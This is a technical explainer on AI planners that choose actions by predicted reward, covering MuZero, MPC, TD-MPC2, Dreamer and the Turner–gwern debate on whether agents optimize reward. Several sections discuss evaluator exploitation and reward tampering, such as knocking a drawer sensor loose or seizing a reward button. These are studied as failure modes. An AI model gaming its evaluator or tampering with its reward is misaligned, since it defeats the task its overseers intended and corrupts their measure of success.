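# Agents that plan by maximizing predicted reward

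## Reward during training and reward at decision time

Some AI systems, usually called planners, choose what to do by predicting reward, a number that represents how well things are going. Each time a planner has to act, it generates several candidate actions, estimates how much reward each would lead to, and uses those estimates to choose. Chess programs work roughly like this, as do some robots and services that draw several answers from a language model and return the one that a second model scores highest.

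Reward also shapes the behaviour of many other AI systems during training, but those systems never compute it when they act. The two kinds can look the same from the outside. The difference matters to anyone who builds or audits one, because a planner keeps selecting actions with high predicted reward for as long as it runs, and some of those predictions will be too high.

### The basic vocabulary

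Both kinds of system come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn to act from reward. Sutton and Barto define its terms in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as the control program of a robot arm. The state is the information the agent has about its situation, such as the arm's joint angles and the position of a drawer handle. An action is one of the choices open to the agent, and the reward is a single number the agent receives after each action. For an arm that has to open a drawer, a designer might set the reward to 1 on the step when the drawer opens and 0 on every other step.

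One step's reward is a poor guide to action. Moving the hand to the handle earns nothing, and yet it has to happen first. So the quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, opening the drawer on the next step gives a return of 1, while opening it on the tenth step from now gives 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The arm therefore gets a higher return by opening the drawer sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

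A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) determine what it does. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from then on. For example, the state "hand on the handle, drawer shut" has a reward of 0 but a high value. Sutton and Barto remark that values are much harder to determine than rewards, because the agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values repeatedly from experience.

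Outside simulators and games, engineers may have to estimate even the reward, because it is hard to write a formula for a helpful answer or a graceful movement. They then train a reward model, a function that predicts the reward for a state, an action or an answer. Often they show people pairs of examples, ask which is better, and fit a network to the choices.

### One drawer, two uses of reward

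Suppose a builder trains the arm with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's weights to raise the expected return. The arm attempts the task with some randomness in its movements. After each attempt, the training program calculates the return that followed each action and shifts the weights to make that action more probable, with larger steps for higher returns. In REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, the program also divides the size of each step by the probability that the policy gave the action. Sutton and Barto point out that without this division, actions the policy already takes often would be updated more often and might become the most probable even if they didn't lead to the highest return.

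After enough attempts, the builder freezes the weights and puts the arm to work. The network then turns sensor readings into motor commands without using a reward or comparing alternatives. If someone unplugged the source of the reward signal, the arm would move exactly as before. The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) describes the same training loop, in which the network acts, a separate function scores the finished episodes, and the training algorithm alters the weights. It compares this to a breeder who keeps only the dogs that sit on command, so that eventually the dogs sit without any of them ever getting a biscuit. A reader's comment under the essay rightly notes that a designer can also feed the reward to the network as an input. Whether this kind of training can still produce a policy that pursues reward is a separate dispute.

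In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used a planner to control an arm in a simulated drawer task. At each step, the planner takes the next 20 actions that an imitation policy, trained on ten scripted demonstrations, would carry out. It makes 256 noisy copies of that sequence and runs each one in a physics simulator. A small neural network, trained on comparisons between pairs of short recordings, predicts a reward for every simulated step, and the planner adds up the rewards for each sequence. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher totals. The arm executes only the first action of the averaged sequence, and the planner repeats the process from the new state.

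The arm chooses every movement by its predicted reward. If an engineer replaced the scoring network with one that favoured closed drawers, the arm's next action would change without any retraining. Sutton and Barto illustrate the point with a hypothetical rat in a maze that has four goal boxes, the best worth 4. Suppose the rat finds that this box now holds only 1. If it plans with a map of the maze, it can switch at once to a different route, worth 3. If it relies on stored habits, it has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before its choices change.

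That flexibility has drawbacks. Planning takes time at every decision, which a chess program has but a robot catching a falling cup does not. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory writes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that planning also "inherits the model's errors afresh at every step".

The standard terms for this contrast are decision-time planning and background planning. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a decision-time planner as one that uses its model to choose better actions while interacting with the real environment, and a background planner as one that uses its model to improve itself between those interactions. MuZero, a game-playing program that searches a tree of possible moves, plans at decision time, whereas Dreamer, which practises inside a learned simulation and then acts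 from a policy, plans in the background. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes methods that "amortize" imagination into a policy, meaning that they do the computation once, in training, and store the result in the weights. A plainer name for the result is a "trained policy", and its opposite is explicit search, which scores several candidates at the moment of decision.

A learned value function in an agent's code is weak evidence that the agent plans by maximizing predicted reward. Many policy-gradient methods train a value function alongside the policy to make the weight updates more reliable, and the finished agent can act without using it. An auditor has to find out whether any part of the system scores alternative actions while it is running.

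### The four parts of a planner

Every planner has a source of candidates (the proposals), an evaluator that scores each candidate, and a selection rule that turns the scores into an action. Most planners also have a world model, which predicts what would happen after each candidate. A planner doesn't need a world model when the candidate is itself the outcome, such as a written answer.

Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player is about the simplest example. It considers every legal move, looks up the resulting position in a table of estimated winning chances, and usually takes the move with the highest entry. The table is the only part it learns. *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for teams of agents, is much more complex. A trained network samples candidate action sequences, a second network predicts the states that follow, and a third predicts the reward at each step. The planner picks the sequence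 with the highest discounted sum of predicted rewards, executes its first action, and plans again from what the agents then observe. Replanning from real observations keeps the world model's errors from accumulating beyond one short prediction.

| Planner | Proposals | World model | Evaluator | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe player in Sutton and Barto | every legal move | rules of the game | learned table of winning chances | highest entry, with occasional random moves |
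| Drawer planner in Bakshi and Bose | learned policy plus random noise | physics simulator | learned reward model | average weighted by score |
| *MA-WAM* | learned | learned | learned reward model | highest total |
| Best-of-n with a language model | learned | none | reward model or verifier | highest score |

Best-of-n, in the last row, means drawing n answers from a model and returning the one the evaluator scores highest. A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. Examples are a program's test suite and a formal proof checker.

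The selection rule is normally fixed arithmetic. Every other part can be learned, and one learned network may be used in two places. *GEM-MPC* (2026) describes robot controllers in which a trained policy supplies some of the candidates and a broad random distribution supplies the rest, in case the policy has missed something. The same policy helps to estimate the return beyond the last step that the planner simulates. Because a trained policy is often part of a planner, asking an engineer what scores the candidates, and when, can be more useful than asking whether the system is a policy or a planner.

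A planner's proposals and its evaluator can also fail separately. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Visual Quality* with a robot policy in simulated kitchens. At each of 48 decision points, they sampled 16 candidate movements, tried every one from the same starting state, and let the same policy finish the task. Picking a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. A perfect evaluator, which picked a successful candidate whenever there was one, would have succeeded 79.2% of the time. In the remaining fifth of cases, no evaluator could have helped because all 16 candidates failed. The candidates included both successes and failures at only 6 of the 48 points, so the choice mattered only there. The learned scores they tested recovered little of the ten-point gap between random and perfect selection. The sample is small and covers only four tasks, but the same method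 can be used on other planners to check how much a better evaluator could help with the existing proposals.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far selection moves a planner's output away from its proposals. It is zero when every candidate keeps its original weight and rises as the weight gathers on a few. For 256 equally weighted candidates, spreading the weight over the best half gives a KL divergence of about 0.7, and putting it all on one gives about 5.5. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement, but it can reveal that a supposed planner hardly plans. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, one evaluator built on a vision-language model gave all four candidates the same score at 79.1% of decisions. The program broke ties by taking the first candidate, so the evaluator had no effect on those decisions.

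### Two places where things go wrong

The planner sees only the evaluator's score, which may be a wrong estimate of the true return, meaning how well the executed behaviour meets the intended objective. In evaluator exploitation, the planner selects candidates because the evaluator overrates them, and true return suffers. Bakshi and Bose show this effect in a simulated drawer-opening task. The imitation policy alone opened the drawer in all 10 runs, with a return of 898. Planning with the true reward as the evaluator raised the return to 1,090. The planner then searched against a reward model trained on 300 pairs labelled by one person. With gentle search, where the scores barely change the candidates' weights, the drawer opened in all 20 runs. With hard search, where nearly all the weight goes to the top scorers, it stayed shut in all 20, and in a recorded episode the arm pulled about 10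 cm short of the handle. The planner used an exact simulator as its world model, so bad physics cannot explain the result. The experiments used small networks in simulation, and the numbers would differ elsewhere. Errors in a world model can also reduce true return, since the evaluator then scores a future that will not happen.

The other problem can arise even when every prediction is correct, because an agent may be able to change how it is evaluated. For example, if the reward is the reading from a sensor on the drawer, one candidate movement might knock the sensor loose and leave it stuck on "open". An evaluator that predicts the reading will give that movement a high score, and the reading will in fact be high. More data and a better network would only make the prediction more certain. Changing the reward function, or the information it receives, instead of doing the task is called reward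 tampering.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) discusses a similar case, in which a person trains a machine to put away trash by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Turner argues that a policy shaped by those presses would have little reason to seize the button. A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient training without a world model, which excludes planners of the kind in the table. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent that maximizes reward outright, would take control of its own reward signal, but considers this irrelevant in practice, knowing of no real training method that leads towards AIXI. Turner offers arguments for these claims but no experiments. Whether a planner would seize the button depends largely on what its evaluator is designed to score, which someone can inspect. A plan to seize the button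 scores well if the evaluator predicts button presses, but gains nothing if the evaluator scores the predicted amount of trash in the can.

### What a builder or assessor has to find out

Someone who must build a planner, or decide whether to trust one, can take the questions in this order:

1. How does the system get from predicted reward to an action, and how many candidates does it compare on the way?
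2. Does it in fact optimize predicted reward when it acts, or does it only look that way from its behaviour?
3. Why should searching harder turn up the evaluator's errors, when the evaluator is right about most candidates?
4. How much true return does the planner lose to a learned reward, and what test would show it before deployment?
5. Can plans exploit the world model as well?
6. If the candidates are written answers, how large can n grow before best-of-n starts to pick worse ones?
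7. Does a verifier remove the problem, or does it leave gaps of its own?
8. What have the reward model and the value function learned to respond to?
9. Which reward function should score a plan that would alter the reward function?
10. How hard should the planner search, and what should make it stop?
11. Would a policy trained on the same reward be safer than searching at all?

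## How planners turn predicted reward into an action

A planner may compare anywhere from three to several thousand candidates before each action, and how it finds and compares them depends mostly on the type of action. When the choices are few and distinct, as in chess, planners usually build a tree of possible continuations and make most of their predictions along the promising branches. When an action is a list of continuous quantities, such as the torques on a robot's joints, they usually sample many short action sequences and refine the best ones.

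### MuZero's three networks

DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead with a program that contained the rules of the game. MuZero has no such program and learns a model to look ahead with. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

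- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 Atari screens, into a hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The superscript k counts imagined steps.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

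A hidden state is an array of numbers, and training doesn't require it to resemble a board or a screen. It only has to support correct predictions of reward, value and policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason MuZero matters, since it means a world model can be useful without predicting pixels. But an engineer can't look at a hidden state and see which position the planner is considering. MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the real position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network to give illegal moves a low probability.

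In the board games, the only reward is the result at the end (+1, 0 or −1), so the search uses only predicted value. In Atari, the rewards are the points scored during play, so the search uses both predicted reward and predicted value.

### One simulation

Before each move, MuZero builds a search tree from the current situation by running simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows one path down the tree and adds one node, without playing the game to its end. For every action a at a node s, the tree stores a visit count N(s, a), a mean return Q(s, a) and a prior probability P(s, a) from the policy network.

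The simulation starts at the root. At each node it takes the action with the highest score under a formula called pUCT:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + ln((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions at the node, c₁ is 1.25 and c₂ is 19,652. The Q term favours actions that have led to high predicted returns so far. The rest is a bonus for actions that have a high probability under the policy network and few visits so far. Even after 800 visits, the logarithm adds only about 0.04, so the bracket stays close to 1.25.

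The simulation eventually reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried. The dynamics function then predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function outputs that state's policy and value. Each simulation therefore requires one call to each of these two networks, however deep the tree is.

The program then updates every action on the path. For an action that lies m steps above the end of the path, the new estimate of the return is the sum of the predicted rewards on the way down plus the value at the end, all discounted:

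G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₘ + γᵐv

Suppose the predicted rewards are 0, 10 and 0, the value at the end is 50, and the discount γ is 0.997, as in MuZero's Atari experiments. Then the estimate G is 9.97 + 49.55, or about 59.5. Q(s, a) is the average of the estimates from all simulations that took action a in state s.

The bonus only makes sense if Q lies between 0 and 1, whereas Atari scores can run to hundreds of thousands. MuZero therefore rescales Q by the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Engineers then don't have to set a scale for each game, but rescaling can stretch small differences. For example, if all the values in a tree lie between 0.50 and 0.60, the rescaled values run from 0 to 1.

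### Choosing the move, with one wrong value

After the last simulation, MuZero chooses by visit count and not by predicted return. A high average may rest on a single estimate, whereas an action collects many visits only if its estimates stay high as the search looks further. During training, MuZero picks action a with probability

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all actions b and the temperature T falls from 1 to 0.25 as training goes on. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026), which is about planning in real time, describes the usual practice after training, which is to play the most-visited action.

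This example shows how an error in the value network affects the choice of move. The root has two actions, A and B, which the policy network considers equally likely. There are no intermediate rewards, the discount is 1, and the values already lie between 0 and 1, so the example omits rescaling. Every simulation through A returns 0.6, and every simulation through B returns 0.5. Both values are correct, so A is the better move.

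After six simulations, A and B have three visits each. The bonus for each is 0.5 × 1.25 × √6 / 4, or 0.38. A's score is 0.98 and B's is 0.88, so the next simulation goes to A. As A's visit count rises, its bonus shrinks, and the search eventually returns to B. After 50 simulations, A has 32 visits and B has 18. With T = 1, MuZero would play A 64% of the time, and with T = 0.25 it would play A 91% of the time.

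Now suppose the value network overrates B:

| What simulations through B return | Visits to A | Visits to B | Most-visited action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time (correct) | 32 | 18 | A |
| 0.8 the first time, 0.5 afterwards | 31 | 19 | A |
| 0.8 every time | 13 | 37 | B |

One wrong leaf value shifts only one visit, because later estimates dilute it. The search changes its move only when the network also overrates the positions beyond B. This can easily happen, since the same network evaluates all of them. If it mistakes a doomed group of stones in Go for a safe one, it will probably make the same mistake a move later. More simulations don't help in that case. With 800 simulations, about 720 visits go to B, so its share rises from 74% to 90%.

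### What MuZero learns from its own search

The search also produces the training data. MuZero plays games, stores them, and later unrolls its model for five imagined steps from positions in them. At each step, training pulls the three predictions towards three targets:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The target for the reward is u, the reward the game actually gave. The target for the value is z, which in board games is the final result. In Atari, z is the sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The target for the policy is π, the share of visits each action received. The last term discourages large weights. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) stresses that the policy learns from the search's improved choices, not directly from the moves in the games. The search improves on the policy network, the network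 learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from better proposals. Researchers call this loop expert iteration.

A value error can therefore spread for a while. In the last row of the table, the policy network would learn to give B a probability of 74%, and later searches would visit B even more. Real outcomes correct this during training, because games that continue from B end badly and lower the value target. The correction stops once an engineer freezes the weights.

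### What MuZero's search costs and gains

Searching at every move takes a lot of computation. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 16 of Google's TPU chips to train the networks and 1,000 to play the training games. In a real-time setting, the environment keeps changing while the planner searches, so it may choose an action too late. The agents in *Finding the Time to Think* commit to their next few actions and search from the state those actions will lead to. This requires an exact simulator, and MuZero's learned model is not exact.

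MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without knowing the rules. In Atari, it beat the best previous model-free program (one that learns without a world model) on 42 of 57 games. Extra search helped mainly in Go, where planning with the learned model worked about as well as planning with a perfect simulator, even when the planner had ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second used in training. In Atari, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations. MuZero scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are rare. A planner that has never received a reward has no basis for predicting one, so it has no predicted reward to guide its search.

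### How much does the search itself contribute?

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose moves during training, and to choose moves in the final test. It played well in Atari even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network, so it isn't clear that a trained agent still needs to search. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched search off for some of these uses and left it on for others.

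They ran eight tasks: two Atari games, a toy version of Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks. On their scale, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of the full MuZero. None of the versions in this table searches in the final test, and the tasks are in order of the last column, lowest score first:

| Task | Search for training targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
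|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute its targets, had a median of 46.7. So searching during training accounted for about four fifths of the gain over that version, and searching in the final test added the remaining ten points.

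Those ten points are a median, and the effect of search varies widely between tasks. With search in the final test, the agent won 72% of its Go games against a program of strong amateur level, compared with 40% without search. It scored 620 on the acrobot task with search and 203 without, and solved 97% of Sokoban puzzles with search and 85% without. Search made no difference in Hero. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that skipping search at test time to save computation may be sensible in many standard environments. They also note that these environments may not demand much reasoning.

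Their other experiments varied the amount of search. For learning, a tree only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. In the final test, they raised the budget to as many as 625 simulations on every task except Go. The median result was 4.7 points lower than with the standard budget, and they suggest that errors accumulating in the world model may be the cause. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator helped by a median of only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the planner hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

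Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each depth, ignores the policy network and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the planner had the true simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once, but picking the highest-valued action did much worse than following the policy network. The researchers think this happened because the value function had larger errors on actions the policy seldom takes, and breadth-first search keeps scoring those actions. In the normal MuZero, the prior P in the pUCT formula steers the search away from them. A planner that considers a wider range of actions may therefore need a more accurate value function.

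All these agents had trained with some form of lookahead and were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so their policy networks had already learned much of what search could add. The tasks were also mostly deterministic and fully visible. An agent in an unfamiliar situation might gain more from looking ahead, or less if its value function is unreliable there.

### Planners that sample action sequences

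A search tree needs a manageable list of actions at each node, which a robot with 20 joints doesn't have because each joint can receive any torque within a range. The usual approach for such robots is model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the planner looks for a sequence of actions over a short horizon of H steps that maximizes the predicted return. It then executes only the first action and replans, as the drawer planner in the first section does.

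The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a simple way to find the sequence:

1. Draw several hundred action sequences from a normal distribution, with its own mean and spread for each step.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Keep the few with the highest totals, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and spread to those of the elites, and go back to step 1.

After a few rounds, the distribution has narrowed around one plan, and the planner executes the first action of its mean.

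Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) gives every sequence a weight instead of keeping some and dropping the rest. If Sᵢ is the predicted return of sequence i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ / λ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ / λ)

and the new plan is the weighted average of all the sequences. The temperature λ determines how sharply the weights favour the best scores. Here are the weights for three sequences with predicted returns of 10, 9 and 5:

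| Temperature λ | Return 10 | Return 9 | Return 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At λ = 10, the planner hardly departs from its proposals. At λ = 0.1, it picks the top-scoring one, much like the hard search that left the drawer shut in Bakshi and Bose's experiment. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, so if an engineer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same weights. Some programs multiply by the constant where this formula divides by it, so a higher "temperature" makes the planner favor high scorers more strongly. Anyone auditing a planner should therefore read the code as well as the setting.

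Sampling is easy to run in parallel and needs only scores from the evaluator, so the evaluator can be any program that produces them. The normal distribution can cause problems when good plans differ. If one passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run straight into it. The samples also cover a smaller share of the possible plans as the number of joints and steps grows.

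### TD-MPC2 and the value at the end of the plan

With a short horizon, the planner ignores everything that happens later. A long horizon costs more computation and requires a world model that stays accurate for longer. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, which introduced the TD-MPC planner in 2022, combines a short horizon with a learned value function that estimates the rest of the return. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) improved the design in *TD-MPC2*. Like MuZero, it plans in hidden states, written z, and never predicts images. For its horizon of three steps, the score of a sequence is

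S = R(zₜ, aₜ) + γR(zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²R(zₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + γ³Q(zₜ₊₃, aₜ₊₃)

R is the learned reward model and Q is the learned value function, which here takes an action as well as a state.

The last term, the value function's estimate, usually dominates. If a robot earns a reward of 1 on every step indefinitely and γ = 0.99, the full return is 100. The three predicted rewards supply about 3 of that, and the value function supplies about 97. Anyone trying to understand such a planner's choices should therefore examine the value function first, even though the system also has a reward model.

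In each planning round, TD-MPC2 scores 512 action sequences, 24 of them from a trained policy. It then takes a weighted average of the best 64, which combines the elites of CEM with the weights of MPPI. It starts from the previous step's plan, shifted forward by one step, and runs six rounds, or eight for robots with 20 or more action dimensions. With six rounds, it scores about 3,000 sequences to choose one action. To reduce bias in the value function, TD-MPC2 trains five copies of it and computes each training target from the lower of the estimates from two copies picked at random.

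Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It outperformed earlier methods, including DreamerV3, in all four groups of tasks. In the hardest manipulation task, picking up any of 74 different objects, TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods didn't learn the task with the same amount of practice. Each result is an average over three training runs. On ten tasks with camera images as input, TD-MPC2 performed about as well as the best alternatives. It can't handle discrete actions, such as pressing game buttons, and Hansen and colleagues describe extending it to such actions as an open problem.

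### Planners with a goal in place of a reward

Some planners have no reward model. One is V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025 for robot arms. The operator supplies a picture of the desired result. An encoder network turns this picture and the current camera image into hidden states, and a world model predicts the hidden state that each candidate action sequence would lead to. The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to find the sequence whose predicted state is closest to that of the goal picture.

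Planning toward a goal picture needs no reward labels, and a new task requires only a new picture. Hansen and colleagues point out that the distance to the goal can itself serve as a reward, in the general sense of a measure of task completion. But a picture can't specify that a task be done quickly or without spilling. Distance can also mislead over several steps, since an arm may have to move away from the goal to get around an obstacle. Errors in the learned encoder can make the distance wrong too. If the encoder maps a cup in the gripper and a cup just behind the gripper to nearly the same hidden state, the planner will score the two almost equally.

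### Dreamer: reward predictions that train a policy

Dreamer trains a policy using the components of a planner. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe its third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It has a world model with a reward head (a small output network that predicts reward), a value function called the critic, and a policy called the actor. All three learn at the same time, while the agent acts in its environment and stores what happens.

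Training the actor takes four steps. The program starts from a stored situation, and the actor and the world model together produce an imagined sequence of 16 states. The reward head assigns a reward to each state, and the critic estimates the return beyond the last one. The program then works backwards through the sequence and computes a return for each step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's estimate and γ is 0.997. The constant λ, which is unrelated to the temperature in MPPI, lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, each return consists of one predicted reward and the critic's estimate of the next state. When λ is 1, each return contains all the predicted rewards to the end of the imagined sequence. The program then makes an action more probable if its return was above the critic's estimate, and less probable if it was below. This is the policy-gradient method from the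 first section, applied to imagined experience.

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer chooses each action by sampling from its actor "without lookahead planning". It does not use the reward head or the critic at this stage, but the reward head's errors still matter because the actor learns from them. Hafner's team noticed that randomly initialized reward heads and critics could predict large rewards at the start of training, which delayed learning. They solved this by initializing the output weights to zero, so that the first predictions were zero.

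This approach takes little computation to choose an action, since one pass through the networks is enough, whether the choices are game buttons or joint movements. Dreamer, which works this way, performed well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Dreamer needs a lot of practice, however. Scientific American (2025) reported that it takes about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes. If the designers change the reward, they have to train the actor again.

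Dreamer 4 learns its policy without practicing in the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first train a large world model on recorded video. They then add a reward head and a policy that imitates the recorded actions, and finally improve the policy entirely inside the world model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

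Two features of that last stage limit how far the policy can follow a mistaken reward prediction. A KL-divergence penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the recordings. The update also depends only on whether a return was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it also means a hugely overrated outcome changes the policy no more than a slightly overrated one. Neither feature corrects the reward head, and the agent never tries its plans in the real game during training. The larger world model also takes more compute to run, with four passes through the network for each imagined frame.

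### Language models as planners

Planners for websites and computer programs can use a language model for every part of planning. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a version of one such planner, WebDreamer, that uses only Qwen3-VL-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. At each step, the model proposes three actions. For each action, it writes three separate descriptions of what would happen next, sometimes several steps ahead. It then rates every description ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The program executes the action with the highest average rating, so choosing each action takes nine descriptions and 90 ratings.

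Choosing one of three equally weighted candidates is mild selection, with a KL divergence of at most 1.1, compared with 5.5 for one of 256. This limits both how much the planner can exploit the evaluator and how much it can improve its actions. The paper's main finding is that such agents gain little from a world model when they also have a tutorial for the task.

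## Telling whether a system optimizes predicted reward

Someone who can observe only the behavior of MuZero, TD-MPC2 and Dreamer might not notice that Dreamer, unlike the other two, doesn't compare actions while it runs. Even people who know exactly how such a system works disagree about whether it optimizes reward, partly because they mean different things by the phrase. Much of the disagreement goes back to a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher.

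### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner challenges the assumption that an agent trained on reward will end up pursuing reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a machine puts away trash. If the machine were a reward optimizer, it would prefer a dirty floor with the button pressed to a clean floor without a button press.

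The argument has four steps:

1. Reward reaches the network only through weight updates, so the network never uses it to compare its options.
2. Each update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, so they are more likely to run again in similar situations.
3. Early in training, those computations concern the task, such as recognizing trash and finding the can. No computation about reward has earned any reward yet, so training has none to strengthen.
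4. The network may later become able to predict that pressing the button produces reward. By then, what it has learned favours putting trash away, and nothing in it favours the button.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make the last step clearer. A machine that has learned to tidy floors has no obvious reason to grab a device that rewrites its weights.

Training agents for high reward doesn't necessarily make them seek reward because, as Turner argues, training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Reward-seeking is therefore only one of several possible results, and the argument doesn't show how likely each one is.

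Turner also discusses the theorems that guarantee some learning algorithms reach an optimal policy. These theorems assume that the agent explores everything, but a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner's 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimization). The original text already named AIXI as one clear exception, calling it explicitly a reward maximizer. AIXI, proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more, and programs that contradict AIXI's experience drop out. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs. No computer can run it, because the calculation would never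 finish.

### Why the argument doesn't cover planners

The first step of Turner's argument fails for a planner. The program scores each candidate by predicted reward and favours the high scores, so predicted reward directly affects every decision. An engineer wrote that comparison into the code, so it doesn't depend on which computations training strengthened.

Turner's reasoning still applies to the evaluator, which is usually a trained network. A reward model trained on the trainer's button presses might respond to trash in the can, to a clean floor, or to the trainer's hand moving towards the button, since all three accompanied reward. The planner will favour plans that score well on whichever of these the network learned. It optimizes the evaluator's output, which may differ from the reward the evaluator was trained on.

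### The dispute over AlphaZero

The pseudonymous writer gwern, who has argued with Turner about this, holds that tree search clearly optimizes reward. If the search runs long enough, it reaches the end of the game, and the actual results outweigh the network's estimates. Gwern therefore regards the value network as a cache of earlier search results, which saves time without changing what the program computes. Gwern also notes that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win more certain, and take big risks when they are behind. The search scores only wins and losses, so winning by a larger margin earns no extra reward.

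Turner agrees that a search optimizes reward if it evaluates the ends of its tree with an explicit reward criterion. But AlphaZero evaluates most positions with a learned network, which may have learned to value things that accompanied winning in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner therefore doesn't think the system as a whole optimizes reward. Turner would call a planner reward-driven if it is effective and most of its optimization comes from the search, but points out that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search.

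Several researchers have measured how good such programs are without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) gives Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, from a chess tournament between programs:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

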